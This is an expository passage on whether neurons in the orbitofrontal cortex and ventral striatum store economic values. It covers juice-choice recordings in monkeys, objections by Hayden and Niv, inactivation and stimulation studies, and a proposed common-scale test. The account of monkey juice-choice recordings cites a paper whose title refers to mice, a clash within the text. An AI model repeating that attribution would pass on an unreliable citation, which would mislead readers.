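The strongest evidence for stored values comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between different juices. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of one juice or three drops of another, they infer that a drop of the first is worth three times as much to it as a drop of the second. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) describes three groups of cells they found. Activity in the first group varies with the value of one of the juices on offer, in the second with the value of the chosen juice, and in the third with which juice the animal chose. The first group could supply the inputs to a comparison, and the other two reflect its result.

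Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein accept that such experiments provide evidence for quantities closely related to action values. Hayden and Niv object that neurons in an early study may have reflected a preference between the two options, because they responded weakly to a food when the alternative was better and strongly to the same food when the alternative was worse. Other studies, including one by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, found responses that depended less on the alternative. Hayden and Niv also point out that with only a few options, a neuron that merely identifies an option can seem to track its value.

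Stimulating a brain region or switching it off can show whether it influences choices, but not necessarily whether it stores values, because interfering with a stored policy would also change behaviour. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites electrical stimulation experiments as showing that the values in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices. Switching the region off disrupted choices in mice, but *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect in rats.

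*Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Activity in the monkey ventral striatum first followed the value of an offered object and later the monkey's choice. Stimulation made monkeys more likely to accept the object at some of the 56 sites tested, and less likely at others. The effects were clearest for objects of medium value. But any fixed change in the log-odds of accepting changes the probability most when the animal is undecided. Adding 0.5 raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. The clearer effect at medium values therefore doesn't show whether the stimulation changed a value or the policy itself.

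Coddington and colleagues found that mice with larger dopamine responses to the tone also licked more before the water arrived, but the larger responses did not directly cause the extra licking. When the researchers boosted the response on randomly selected trials, the mice licked 2.3 times per second on average, the same as without stimulation.

Hayden and Niv propose a further test, which they believed nobody had yet run. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two symbols that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as a different symbol that promises 0.2 ml. The animal must not have seen the two symbols together before, or it could have learned the pair as a separate option. The response to an option should also stay the same when experimenters make the animal prefer it by showing it more often, without changing the amount of juice.
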